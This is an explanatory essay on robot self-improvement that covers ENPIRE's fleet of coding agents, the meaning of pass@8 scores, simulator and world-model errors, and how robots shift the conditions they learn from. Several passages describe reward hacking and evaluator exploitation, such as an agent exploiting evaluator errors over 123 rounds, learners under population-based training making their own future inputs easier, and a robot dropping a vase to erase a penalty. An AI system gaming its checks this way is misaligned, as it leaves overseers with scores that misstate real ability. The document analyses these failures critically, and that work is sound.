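In Eureka, an early example, a language model revises the reward code using statistics from simulated training. The first version might reward a robot hand for moving close to a cup. If the trained hand hovers beside the cup without closing, the next version might add a reward for contact. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *ENPIRE* that this method relies on thousands of simulated attempts per minute, far more than any physical robot could make.

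ENPIRE, a system from NVIDIA and two universities, runs the search on physical robots instead and lets the agents change far more than the reward. It has four modules:

- *Environment* resets the scene and judges whether an attempt succeeded.
- *Policy Improvement* trains or rewrites the policy.
- *Rollout* runs the policy on one or more robots and records the results.
- *Evolution* is where coding agents read the logs and published research, change the training code, and decide which ideas to pursue.

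People are most involved in the first module. For each task, they describe the goal, record a few minutes of successes and failures, and specify how accurate and how fast the success detector must be. Coding agents then write the detector and the reset program, and people assess the results. The detector for a zip tie, for example, uses two camera views to check whether the strap has gone through the head. Fixed limits also restrict where and how the arms can move. Once this setup is complete, the agents can use the detector and the reset program but can no longer change them, so they can't improve their score by weakening the test.

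The resets also narrow the task. For tasks that depend on contact, they return the robot to the start of the hardest part. In pin insertion, each attempt begins with the pin already in the gripper, above the hole. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well the robot would do the whole task.

The fleet has eight identical stations. Each has two arms, several cameras, a computer and its own coding agent. The agents share code through Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to software, so an agent at one station can copy an idea that worked at another. The agents can write control programs, train a network on demonstrations, use reinforcement learning, or combine these methods.

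NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page shows the ideas from one run on pin insertion, numbered up to 86. Most brought no improvement. The most useful change of method, keeping the policy close to the demonstrations during reinforcement learning, added 10.8 percentage points to the team's average success rate. A smaller training batch added 0.9. The page also shows a gain of 12.5 points from a step labelled "Re-evaluate". If that step only repeated the test, as the label suggests, measurement error in this run was larger than the effect of any single idea.

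More robots shortened the search, though by much less than their number.

| Physical task | One agent and robot | Eight agents and robots | Total robot time, one against eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 against 16 hours |
| Pin insertion | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | Over 1.5 against 5.3 hours |

The last column gives the search time multiplied by the number of robots, including idle time. Robots stand idle while their agents read logs, write code or wait for the language model to respond. In a larger team, the agents also spend more time summarising one another's work, so each robot is active for a smaller share of the search. Token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to team size up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a larger team finds a good policy sooner but uses disproportionately more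 tokens.

The experiments also show that the search is much harder on a physical robot than in simulation. Xiao and colleagues gave Push-T to the coding agents Codex (running GPT-5.5), Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Kimi Code (Kimi K2.6). All three solved it in simulation, where Codex and Claude Code reached 95% within about two hours and Kimi Code took twice as long. On the physical robot, two of the three failed. Friction and the block's movements varied between trials and between machines, so a program that worked once might fail the next time, and the agents had more trouble judging whether an edit had improved the program or the trial had succeeded by luck.

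After the pin-insertion search, the agents wrote a summary of what they had learned. New agents given this summary reached a high success rate at inserting a graphics card into a motherboard. Xiao and colleagues don't report a success rate for agents without the summary, and only a matched comparison with such agents could show recursive gain.

### What ENPIRE's 99% success rate means

The ENPIRE paper's abstract reports a 99% success rate on physical tasks such as Push-T, pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. The project page labels this figure "pass@8", which means it counts as a success if the robot completes the task at least once in up to eight tries.

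This is a much easier standard than succeeding at the first try. If the tries were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in eight would be

1 − (1 − *p*)⁸.

For the chance of at least one success in eight tries to equal 0.99, the chance of eight failures in a row, (1 − *p*)⁸, must be 0.01, where *p* is the chance that a single try succeeds. That gives 1 − *p* = 0.56, so *p* is about 0.44. A robot that failed more than half of its tries could still score 99%.

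The tries are probably not independent, because the robot observes each failure before trying again. A robot that sees the pin caught on the rim of the hole can shift the pin slightly before pushing again. The success rate on the first try could then be even lower than 44%. For example, a robot that succeeded in 20% of first tries and 47% of later tries would also score about 99%.

Dependence can also work in the other direction. If the robot always succeeded on its first try from 99% of starting positions and never succeeded from the rest, it would again score 99%, and its single-try success rate would also be 99%. The published figure is consistent with all of these robots, though they would behave very differently in a factory.

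Xiao and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a useful robot must recover from its mistakes. This is reasonable when the robot can simply try again to insert a pin, but the measure is less suitable when a failed try damages the part or each extra try holds up a production line. Publishing the first-try success rate and the average number of tries would let readers judge both precision and recovery.

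## What simulators and learned world models can replace

Whether a simulator can replace a robot depends on how its results will be used. Most of ENPIRE's coding agents solved Push-T only in simulation, but ASPIRE's simulated practice reduced the work needed on real arms.

Developers use simulation to train a policy, to screen candidate changes before trying them on hardware, and to argue that a robot is safe. Training tolerates the most simulator error, because the simulator only has to be right about which movements work better than others, and a later physical trial can expose mistakes in what the policy learned. For screening, the simulator has to rank the candidates correctly, but their scores can be wrong. If it overrated every candidate by 20 points, it would still pick out the best one. For a safety argument, it has to estimate accurately how often harmful events would really happen,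 including rare ones that nobody thought to simulate.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) similarly says that a world model used for evaluation should preserve policy rankings, success predictions and the "risk profile". But its central measure is how well success rates in the world model agree with real ones, and a model can do well on that while missing rare accidents.

### Where physics simulators go wrong

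A physics simulator calculates the motion of every object in tiny time steps. Contact is especially hard to simulate because a very small difference in position determines whether two surfaces touch, and the forces change abruptly when they do.

Friction alone can determine whether an attempt succeeds. A gripper that squeezes a cup from two sides with force *N* can lift it if 2μ*N* is at least the cup's weight, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A half-kilogram cup weighs 4.9 newtons. If the gripper squeezes with 8 newtons and the simulator sets μ to 0.4, friction can support 6.4 newtons and the cup rises. If the real cup is wet and μ is 0.25, friction supports only 4 newtons and the cup slips. Nothing in that simulator would train a policy to squeeze harder, because 8 newtons is already enough to lift the simulated cup.

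Cloth, cables and food deform in so many ways that simulators have to simplify them or run slowly. Simulated cameras often omit glare, blur and the gaps in depth readings from shiny surfaces. Delay also causes errors, because a simulation can pause while the policy computes but a real arm keeps moving. At half a metre per second, the arm travels 2.5 centimetres during a 50-millisecond delay.

A simulated gripper also shows no wear after a million grasps unless developers model it. People are even harder to simulate. Someone near the robot may reach across its path, or stand closer once they trust it, and developers have little data for predicting such reactions.

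### Narrowing the gap

One remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, mass and lighting in each practice attempt, so the policy has to work across the whole range. If μ varies between 0.2 and 0.6, the policy has to squeeze the half-kilogram cup with at least 12.25 newtons to lift it every time. That is also enough for the wet cup, but it would crush a cup that buckles at 10 newtons. Too narrow a range may exclude the real robot, but widening it too far can make the policy clumsy.

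Measurements from the robot can help set the ranges over which a simulator varies its parameters. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2019), Chebotar and colleagues trained a policy in a randomised simulator, ran it a few times on a physical robot, and adjusted the ranges so that the simulated recordings came closer to the real ones. They then repeated the cycle.

DrEureka (2024), a successor to Eureka, uses a language model to choose the ranges as well as write the reward. It first tests in simulation how far each property can vary before an initial policy stops working, and the language model then proposes ranges based on those limits. DrEureka trained a four-legged robot to walk on top of a yoga ball. The ranges are informed guesses, because the language model does not measure the real ball or floor.

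Another approach keeps real data in the training throughout. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, describe RL-Co, which trains a VLA in two stages. The first stage imitates 20 to 50 real demonstrations of a task along with 1,000 simulated ones, which a program generates by adapting real recordings. The second stage uses reinforcement learning in the simulator, but each update also has to keep the policy close to the real demonstrations. Training minimises

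*L*(reinforcement learning in simulation) + β × *L*(imitation of real demonstrations),

where each *L* is a measure of error and β sets how strongly the real data hold the policy in place.

| Training | OpenVLA, average of four real tasks | π0.5, average of four real tasks | π0.5, pick and place | π0.5, open a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% | 71.9% | 0% |
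| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% | 68.8% | 10% |
| RL-Co | 64.0% | 66.1% | 81.3% | 65% |

OpenVLA and π0.5 are two existing vision-language-action models (VLAs). π0.5 was already fairly good at picking and placing, and simulated demonstrations alone did not improve it. Practice in the simulator helped most with the drawer, although the 65% success rate there comes from only 20 trials, 13 of them successful. Shi and colleagues tested one trained policy per condition, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

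Without real data in either stage, the policy succeeded in only 6.3% of real pick-and-place trials. Heavy randomisation without real data reached 10.9%, but it varied only the textures of the table and background, so this result is not evidence against randomising friction or delay. Altering the appearance of the real recordings gave a success rate of 67.2%, no better than using the original recordings alone.

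### How small errors add up

Even a very accurate simulator can be wrong about a long task, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Let ε be the largest error at any step, measured in *total variation*. Total variation is the largest gap between the simulated and real probabilities of any event, such as a cup tipping over.

Now start the real robot and the model from the same situation, with the same policy. If their probabilities for the next step differ by at most ε, it is possible to pair real outcomes with imagined ones so that the two are identical except in a fraction ε of cases. As long as they stay identical, the policy receives the same observations and chooses its actions in the same way. The chance that they are still identical after *T* steps is therefore at least (1 − ε)^*T*. An imagined attempt can end differently from its real partner only if the two have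 parted, so the error in the predicted success rate is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^*T* ≤ *T*ε.

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 500 (10 seconds at 50 commands per second), the simple bound *T*ε is 0.5, and the more exact expression gives 0.39. The model could then predict 80% success for a policy that actually succeeds only 41% of the time.

This is a worst case, reached only if every mismatch changes the outcome in the same direction. In practice, many errors concern details that do not affect the outcome, such as the shade of the tablecloth. Other errors turn successes into failures or failures into successes, and a policy that reacts to what it sees can recover from some of them. Errors are also uneven. A model may predict an arm's movement through empty space almost perfectly and still be wrong about when the fingers meet the cup, so a low average error does not guarantee a good prediction of success.

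Under this bound, an argument for safety can require a much more accurate model than a comparison of two policies does. Suppose the policies' real success rates differ by 20 points. The model is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if its error for each is less than 10 points, which over 500 steps requires an ε below 0.0002. To confirm that a robot injures somebody in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts, the model's error over a whole attempt would have to be smaller than that rate. That would require an ε below 0.0000002, and an error that rare would appear only about once in five million real steps.

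Training against the model can also lead to a form of reward hacking, because it favours actions whose success the model overestimates. Suppose 100 possible grasps each succeed half the time, and the model's predictions are typically 10 percentage points too high or too low. The grasp with the highest prediction will appear to succeed about 75% of the time, although it is no better than the others. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times. It also moves the policy into situations absent from the model's training data, where ε may be large.

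### Practising inside a learned model

The accuracy of a learned world model depends on what its recordings contain. Human demonstrations show few missed grasps, so a video model trained on them may show the object rising with the gripper even when the fingers closed beside it. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) calls this "hallucinated success" and finds it to be the most common failure of models trained on human data.

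The remedy was to let the robot play. A vision-language model generated instructions such as "push the object forward", and the robot attempted them using a VLA. Unusual wording made the VLA's behaviour less predictable, which was useful because it produced slips, collisions and missed grasps. With limits on its joint movements, the robot could run unattended for up to eight hours. If an object drifted towards the edge of the robot's reach, the system instructed the robot to bring it back.

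Yin and colleagues compared a model trained on six hours of play with one trained on six hours of demonstrations. The two predicted camera images about equally well for successful attempts, but the play-trained model had a lower image error for missed grasps, 0.066 against 0.080. A larger, 30-hour dataset lowered that error slightly further.

They then used the model to train a second network, which chooses the random numbers from which the policy generates its movements. The policy itself had learned from fewer than 10 demonstrations and stayed fixed. This training raised success on the real robot by up to 65% on the better of two tasks, and the robot learned to recover by scooping up an object. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the paper measures it from the original policy in one place and from a policy trained in a weaker world model in another. That weaker model was trained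 on demonstrations. The policy trained in it learned to exploit failures that the model did not detect, and the policy's success rate on the real robot fell.

*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps its imagined attempts short to limit such errors. It combines a video model that predicts what the cameras will show with a value model that scores each predicted image for progress. The policy proposes a short sequence of movements, and the system calculates the sequence's advantage as the average predicted value over the sequence minus the value at the start. This score is available immediately, so the video model does not have to imagine the whole task and predicts at most two sequences ahead from any real starting image.

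Training then works much as it does in RECAP, where the policy receives the advantage as an extra input. Yang and colleagues rebuilt RECAP on π0.5 for comparison because the model it originally used is not public.

| Method | Sort bricks on a moving belt | Pack a backpack | Close a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with demonstrations | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| RECAP on π0.5 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

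RISE still relied on real demonstrations, earlier attempts and human corrections. When these recordings made up 10% of the training data in the later stage, the robot completed the brick task 5% of the time. Its success rate was 50% when they made up 60% of the data, but fell to 30% when they made up 90%, perhaps because the policy had too little freedom to improve.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version of the video model that scored slightly better on one standard measure of realism but followed the robot's commands less closely. A policy trained with it completed the brick task 40% of the time, against 70% for the full system in the same set of comparisons. This fits the warning from Luo and colleagues that a more accurate predictor can still produce less useful training data.

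Saving robot time this way requires more computing. Training the video model took seven days on 16 H100 processors, and adapting it to each task took another three days on eight. The value model needed about a day on eight processors. Together, the adaptation and the value model take roughly 770 processor hours per task before any training of the policy, compared with about 200 for an average round of RECAP.

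RISE uses separate networks for predicting and scoring, whereas *Motus2* (Bi, Zhou et al., 2026) trains one network to propose movements, predict their effects and judge the result. The network generates the movement before the predicted images, so it cannot base the movement on a future it would not know in real use. It imitates only curated successes, but it also learns from failed attempts what happens after a bad movement and how little progress that movement makes.

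For successful attempts, the target score for a segment of length Δ*t* is Δ*t*/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the segment's start time and *T* is the length of the whole attempt. A 10-step segment starting at step 60 of a 100-step success scores 10/40, or 0.25. The system can use these scores to choose among several proposed movements while the robot works, or to train the policy. Using one network to both predict and score outcomes may be efficient, but it makes shared mistakes more likely. If the network wrongly predicts a firm grasp, the part that scores the prediction may miss the error because it uses the same weights.

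A robot's failures can also be starting points for imagined corrections. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy, a world model and a value model on videos of people. The world model predicts visual features and the 3D paths of points rather than complete images, so that what it learns from human hands can transfer to robots. They then adapted the world model and the value model to the robot using recordings of its own successes and failures.

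DGAC (Dynamics-Guided Action Correction) starts from a moment in a failed attempt when the robot could still have recovered. It samples possible corrections, predicts what each would lead to, and adds the one with the highest predicted value to the training data. Average success over seven real tasks on two kinds of robot rose from 40% to 81% without human corrections.

| Method, without human corrections | Average over five real tasks |
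|---|---|
| Imitating expert demonstrations | 41.3% |
| RECAP | 61.3% |
| RISE | 76.0% |
| DGAC | 85.3% |

This comparison is also an outside test of RISE. Chen and colleagues found it 15 points better than RECAP, whereas its developers reported gains of 35 to 45 points. The tasks differed and RISE had no human corrections here, but the smaller gap suggests that the benefit of imagined practice varies a lot. The difference between DGAC and RISE is less certain. All the averages are consistent with 75 trials per method. If so, the gap is seven successes, which could be due to chance.

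DGAC may add corrections to its training data that no robot has ever carried out. Zhou and colleagues do not count a change drawn only from a learned world model as physically grounded. This objection applies only partly to DGAC, because it starts from real failures and uses real attempts to correct its models. PlayWorld's policy practised entirely inside a learned world model, but that model was built from 30 hours of real play.

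### How well imagined scores predict real ones

To check whether a model can screen policies, researchers need a reliable ranking of those policies on physical robots. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) had evaluators at seven universities compare pairs of policies on the same type of robot. Each evaluator could choose the task and scene, which makes the ranking less dependent on one laboratory's table and lighting. The ranking covers seven policies and is based on more than 600 paired episodes.

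Studies usually report two measures of agreement between imagined and real success rates. The *Pearson correlation*, *r*, is 1 if the paired rates lie on a rising straight line. *Mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures how badly the model misranks policies. Each policy's score is the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the model puts on the wrong side of it, or 0 if there is none. MMRV is the average of these scores, so it is 0 for a perfect ranking. If real success rates are 80%, 60% and 50% and the model swaps the last two, MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07.

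| Imagined attempts | Policies | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| HF-WM, on policies from RoboArena | 6 | 0.983 |
| SC3-Eval, familiar task | 4 | 0.984 |
| SC3-Eval, new task | 3 | 0.870 |
| PlayWorld | 18 | 0.877 |

The HF-WM result comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which also reports an MMRV of just 0.002. The world model received the first image and the policy's sequence of commands from each of 90 sessions, and GPT-5 judged the resulting videos. The policy did not have to react to the generated images. The test shows that the model can predict the outcome of a given sequence of movements, but screening a new policy also requires the policy to choose its movements in response to those images.

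*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements with a model that learned from 381 hours of a robot clearing a table. People scored the attempts without knowing which were real. On the familiar task, the scores for imagined and real attempts correlated slightly better when the policies reacted to imagined images than when the model replayed real commands. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a policy can correct for some of the model's drift, which is one reason the error bound is pessimistic.

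The result was weaker when the destinations for rubbish and utensils were swapped. MMRV rose from 0.022 to 0.171, although the table and objects were the same. This test is closer to what matters for self-improvement, because a robot that keeps changing will often attempt things absent from the model's data.

SC3-Eval can detect some of its own errors. The same network estimates which commands would have produced the imagined frames and compares them with the commands it received. If the two sets of commands differ too much, SC3-Eval ends the attempt. Without this check, the correlation over both tasks fell from 0.929 to 0.871.

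The overall correlation of 0.929 should be interpreted carefully because it combines 21 success rates from only seven policies, each scored on following the instruction, lifting objects and placing them. In the published real results, every policy did best at following the instruction and worst at placing. An evaluator that gave all seven policies the average real score for each criterion would therefore reach a correlation of 0.76 without distinguishing between them.

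PlayWorld's comparison covers more policies, but each made only 20 real attempts. For a policy that succeeds half the time, chance typically shifts the success rate measured over 20 attempts by about 11 percentage points, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1.

A high correlation also does not show that the success rates are correct. A model that added 20 percentage points to every policy's rate would still have a correlation of 1, although Tseng and colleagues treat correlation as a measure of absolute calibration. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks look easier than they were, but the comparison used only five real attempts per policy on each task.

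*DreamTrue* (2026) shows how such optimism can arise. Its comparison model often showed tasks being completed even after the grasp had failed. According to the line fitted to that model's results, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would appear to succeed 91% of the time. The improved model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. The reference was a physics simulator rather than a real robot, so any errors in how the simulator models contact would not count against the model.

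Video models usually turn noise into images over several steps. Using fewer steps saves computation but can make the models rank robot policies in the wrong order. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models limited to two steps ranked a policy called Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on the real robot. Models trained to make their internal representations predictable over time still ranked the two correctly.

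Overall, these results support using world models to choose which policies to test on physical robots. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) likewise describes its world model as a starting point before real deployment. The model reproduced arm movements well and preserved the ranking of policies, but objects remained difficult to model.

The evidence for safety is much weaker. *WorldEval* (2025), whose model learned from 1,400 real attempts, reports a strong correlation between success in the model and real success, and also considers whether a world model can identify unsafe policies. A policy that repeatedly hits the table in the model's predictions might reasonably be rejected without a real trial. But the predictions could fail to reveal a dangerous policy if the training data has no examples of the relevant accident.

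### What still needs a physical robot

Simulation can still remove much of the physical work. Suppose a coding agent proposes 20 edits and each needs 30 attempts for a fair test. Testing them all on the robot takes 600 attempts, but if a simulator can pick out the best four, the robot needs only 120. The simulator can also restart an attempt from the exact moment of failure, change one property at a time and try movements that might break a real arm.

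Physics simulators can also run faster than real time. Learned video models are slower. SC3-Eval, for example, takes about 30 seconds on one GB200, a high-end processor, to simulate a 20-second attempt. But several copies can run at once, and none needs a person to reset the table between attempts.

The first task that still requires the real robot is collecting data. A simulator needs measurements of the machine, and a world model needs recorded examples of contact, including failures. Both need new data as the robot improves, because a better policy reaches situations that the previous one never did. A new gripper, a worn fingertip or a different kind of cup can also make an accurate model out of date.

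Physical trials are also needed to find out whether a promising change works. The number of trials depends on how small a difference matters and how serious a mistake would be. If people will work near the robot, quantities such as stopping distance and contact force have to be measured on the actual machine, because a simulator can reproduce them only as far as somebody has already measured and modelled them.

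Claims about recursive gain also need physical tests. If a revised improvement procedure produces policies that score higher in a simulator than its predecessor's, it may have become better at teaching the task or better at finding the simulator's errors. Only physical tests of the policies can distinguish these explanations, although both procedures could do most of their training in simulation.

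## When the robot changes the conditions it learns from

A robot's policy, like a simulator, can go out of date when the situations the robot meets change. Such a change is called a *distribution shift*. Some shifts, such as nightfall, have nothing to do with the robot, but a robot that keeps learning also causes others. As its policy improves, it reaches situations it never reached before, practice wears out its body, and the objects and people around it respond to what it does.

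### New situations

Luo and colleagues give the example of a simple check for whether the robot has lifted an object. The check is useful while the robot mostly misses the object. As the policy improves, the robot may lift the object faster but squeeze hard enough to damage it, and the check still counts this as a success.

World models become outdated in the same way. In PlayWorld, long training inside the model kept raising the imagined reward while success on the real robot fell.

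Luo and colleagues suggest keeping the judge fixed during each update, then testing it against current outcomes and revising it if necessary. The revised judge should also relabel the stored attempts, so that the same standard applies to old and new data. Some test examples have to stay the same throughout, because a judge retrained only on recent failures can stop recognising older ones.

Fixing one part of the system can also move the problem to another part. In a simulated study by Luo and colleagues, an agent added skills over 123 rounds. The changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the target task. Its perception could not represent a relation the task required, and the agent had learned to exploit errors in the evaluator.

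### Wear and drift

A grasping policy lost 5% of its performance in as few as 800 grasps because the robot's fingers wore down, according to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021). QT-Opt's seven arms averaged about 83,000 grasps each, so such wear can appear very early in a long training run. In extreme cases, a walking policy can stop working within weeks.

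*Never Stop Learning* (2020) measured the effect of such changes by deliberately altering a robot and its workspace. A grasping policy's success rate fell from its usual 86% to 76% when the gripper was one centimetre longer, and to 31% under harsh lighting.

Heat has a similar effect but can come and go within a day. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) simulates joints that weaken as they warm up. In their model, a joint has full capacity up to 43°C and only 5% at 75°C. Halfway between, at 59°C, it has about 53%, so a command to move 10 millimetres produces a movement of about 5. Their system, TeAR, reads each joint's temperature, current and voltage and adjusts the command before it reaches the motors. To move the full 10 millimetres at 59°C, it would command about 19, if the arm's limits allow.

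In one simulated lifting task, heat cut a vision-language-action (VLA) model's success rate from 100% to 50%, and TeAR raised it to 65%. On a physical arm, TeAR improved success under heating by 10 to 15%. But when the simulated joints weakened differently from the model used in training, TeAR succeeded 31.8% of the time, barely better than the 30.6% from dividing each command by the assumed capacity, and the policy succeeded 25.6% of the time with no correction.

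Giving a policy information about the robot's physical condition seems to help more than training it for general robustness alone. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), policies that received a measure of each joint's health did better in simulation than policies trained on the same range of damage without that information.

The cause of a drift also determines the remedy. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) distinguishes a biased motor from a joint sensor with the wrong zero point. If a biased motor turns a joint to 32 degrees instead of 30, the sensor reads 32 and the robot can detect the error. If the sensor's zero point is wrong, it can read 30 when the joint is at 32, and the robot needs a camera or some other reference to notice.

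Retraining can hide hardware faults. If a camera mount slips and the policy learns to aim a little to the left to compensate, the robot works again, but it will miss once somebody straightens the camera. *Physical AI* therefore recommends recording the hardware and software configuration with every attempt. More demonstrations are a reasonable response when the robot sees an unfamiliar bottle cap correctly but can't handle it, whereas a worn gripper pad may just need replacing.

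Careful operation can slow the wear. *AutoEval* (2025), a system for testing policies on physical robot arms around the clock, produced similar results in tests two months apart. Its software limited the force at each joint, and the motors rested for 20 minutes every six hours. The drawer had light scratches, but they were too faint to appear in the policy's camera images. In *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (2024), a robot practised for 7.25 days before it needed a repair.

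### When retraining chases its own effects

A robot's surroundings can also respond to its policy. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study the general problem of predictions that influence what they predict. If a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, the high rate makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on data that the previous model helped to produce.

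The simplest case has a single setting, θ. Suppose that using θ changes the data so that the best setting for the next round is *a* + *b*θ. Here *a* is the best setting if θ had no influence, and *b* measures the strength of the influence. Retraining leaves θ unchanged when θ = *a* + *b*θ, which gives

θ = *a*/(1 − *b*).

Each round of retraining multiplies the setting's distance from this point by *b*. The setting converges to the point if |*b*| < 1 and moves further away if |*b*| > 1. If *b* is negative, the setting also switches to the other side of the point each round.

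A household robot might attempt only some of the hard objects it meets, such as wine glasses, and skip those it expects to drop. It gets no practice on what it skips, so attempting less now means it can handle less later. Suppose that after each round of retraining, the share of hard objects it attempts is half the previous share plus 10 percentage points. A robot that starts at 80% will attempt 50% after one round, then 35%, and will eventually settle at 20%. If its developers supply enough demonstrations to raise the 10 points to 30, it will settle at 60%.

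The feedback may be stronger if people also stop asking for help with glasses after seeing one break. With *b* = 1.2 and *a* = −0.1, the balance point is 50%, but a robot that starts above or below it moves further away. If it starts at 60%, it attempts more hard objects every round until it attempts them all, while if it starts at 40%, it stops attempting them after nine rounds. A small difference in early practice then determines whether the robot learns to handle glasses.

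The usual measure, success rate per attempt, can hide this decline. Suppose half of all objects are hard, and the robot attempts every easy object, succeeding with 90% of the easy objects and 40% of the hard ones it attempts. If it cuts its attempts from 80% of hard objects to 20%, its success rate per attempt rises from 68% to 82%, but the share of all objects it handles successfully falls from 61% to 49%. Counting skipped objects as failures would reveal the decline. FIND favors the tasks a robot does worst, which directs the robot back toward hard objects, provided that they are still within reach.

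Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in more general cases if the data depend weakly enough on the model and the measure of error is well behaved. Otherwise it may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when θ is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes limiting how far each round can move the setting. This limit can stop this kind of overshooting, but in the simple model it only slows the runaway when *b* is above 1.

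A setting that retraining no longer changes may still not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus one fifth of the difference between the forecast and 50%. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is correct. A forecast of 83% would be too high, because the coin would then land heads only 77% of the time. But its average squared error would be slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that in other cases retraining can settle on the worst setting of all.

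The theory assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when it is used. This assumption fails when a robot's fingers wear down or people remember what it broke last month. Going back to an earlier policy would then not reproduce the data it once generated.

### Rewards for an easier task

The 83% forecast became more accurate by changing the coin. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news service can predict clicks better by learning its readers' interests, but it can also do so by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict, which changes its inputs.

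It can be desirable for a system to change the conditions it learns from. A collision warning changes its own data by preventing collisions, and a robot's job is usually to change its surroundings. Such changes are a problem when a learner uses them to improve its score in a way its designers did not intend.

Krueger and colleagues built a small test for this. A learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average 0, so the best prediction is 0 for both if the learner doesn't influence them. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an expected total squared error of 2 per round, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second gives about 1.25.

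Ordinary training almost never produced this trick, because it adjusts each prediction using only the current error. The trick often appeared under *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that have made their own future easier therefore tend to survive. Only the training procedure differed between the two cases, since both used the same measure of success.

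Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news service. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. This extra shift appeared only in learners with more than 60% accuracy. The researchers had programmed the simulated readers to respond to recommendations, so the experiment does not show how often this happens with real people.

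One countermeasure is to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's changes benefit the next learner in that copy. This worked well in the small tests but not in the simulated news service.

There is more evidence that robots change the conditions they learn from than that they have an incentive to do so. The oven mitt that Mirchandani and colleagues used became harder to hang after hours of handling. In *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot walking on a fibreboard floor made dust that changed the friction of its feet. Both changes were by-products that the robots had no reason to seek.

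Software that selects policies by their success over a whole day could reward them for making their own later attempts easier. In a system like FIND, each attempt begins with the scene the last one left, so a policy that always put the cube down in the easiest corner would score better on later attempts without being better at picking cubes up. Starting some test attempts from randomly chosen positions would reveal whether a higher score came from skill or from easier starts.

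### Changing the room on purpose

People often deliberately make a robot's task easier, which can be sensible. Lupu and colleagues put markers on their robot so that an overhead camera could track it and calculate its reward, and gave it flexible foot covers for better grip. They also reversed the rewarded direction whenever the robot walked out of a circle, so that it turned back without a reset. With this setup, the robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour.

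A robot could make similar changes itself by moving a chair, sticking a marker on a drawer or building a fixture to hold a cup still. Luo and colleagues offer a rule for deciding whether such an investment pays. If it costs *C*₀ to set up, and use *i* saves *s*ᵢ but requires *m*ᵢ of upkeep, it pays for itself when

∑(*s*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) > *C*₀

before the task, the scene or the robot changes. A fixture that takes six hours to build, saves 10 minutes per use and needs 2 minutes of upkeep breaks even after 45 uses. If the household buys different cups after 30 uses, two hours of work are lost.

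Luo and colleagues apply the rule separately to each resource, such as robot time and human attention. It should also be applied separately to each person affected. Moving a chair out of the way may save the robot 20 seconds per trip but leave a blind resident unable to find the chair. The robot's records would show only the faster trips. Changes like this need the consent of the people who use the room, and a complete account has to include their time and inconvenience.

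Changes to a robot's surroundings also make it harder to tell whether the robot itself has improved. Suppose its success rate rises from 60% to 85% after it retrains and also gets a fixture. If the new policy succeeds only 62% of the time without the fixture, the robot has learned very little. The higher rate may still be useful in that kitchen, but it is weak evidence of how well the robot would do in another.

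### Penalties for side effects

Designers could try to discourage unwanted changes by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

task reward − λ × (difference from a baseline),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If moving the chair saves time worth 0.1 of reward but costs a penalty of 0.2, the robot does better by going around it. The difficulty lies in choosing the baseline and measuring the difference.

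If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the penalty also covers changes that people make. For example, if a resident pulls out a chair to sit down, the robot can reduce its penalty by pushing the chair back.

The baseline could instead be the room as it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but this creates a different failure. Suppose the robot earns a reward for catching a vase that is about to fall. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a difference from the baseline and incurs a penalty. After collecting the reward, the robot can remove the penalty by dropping the vase.

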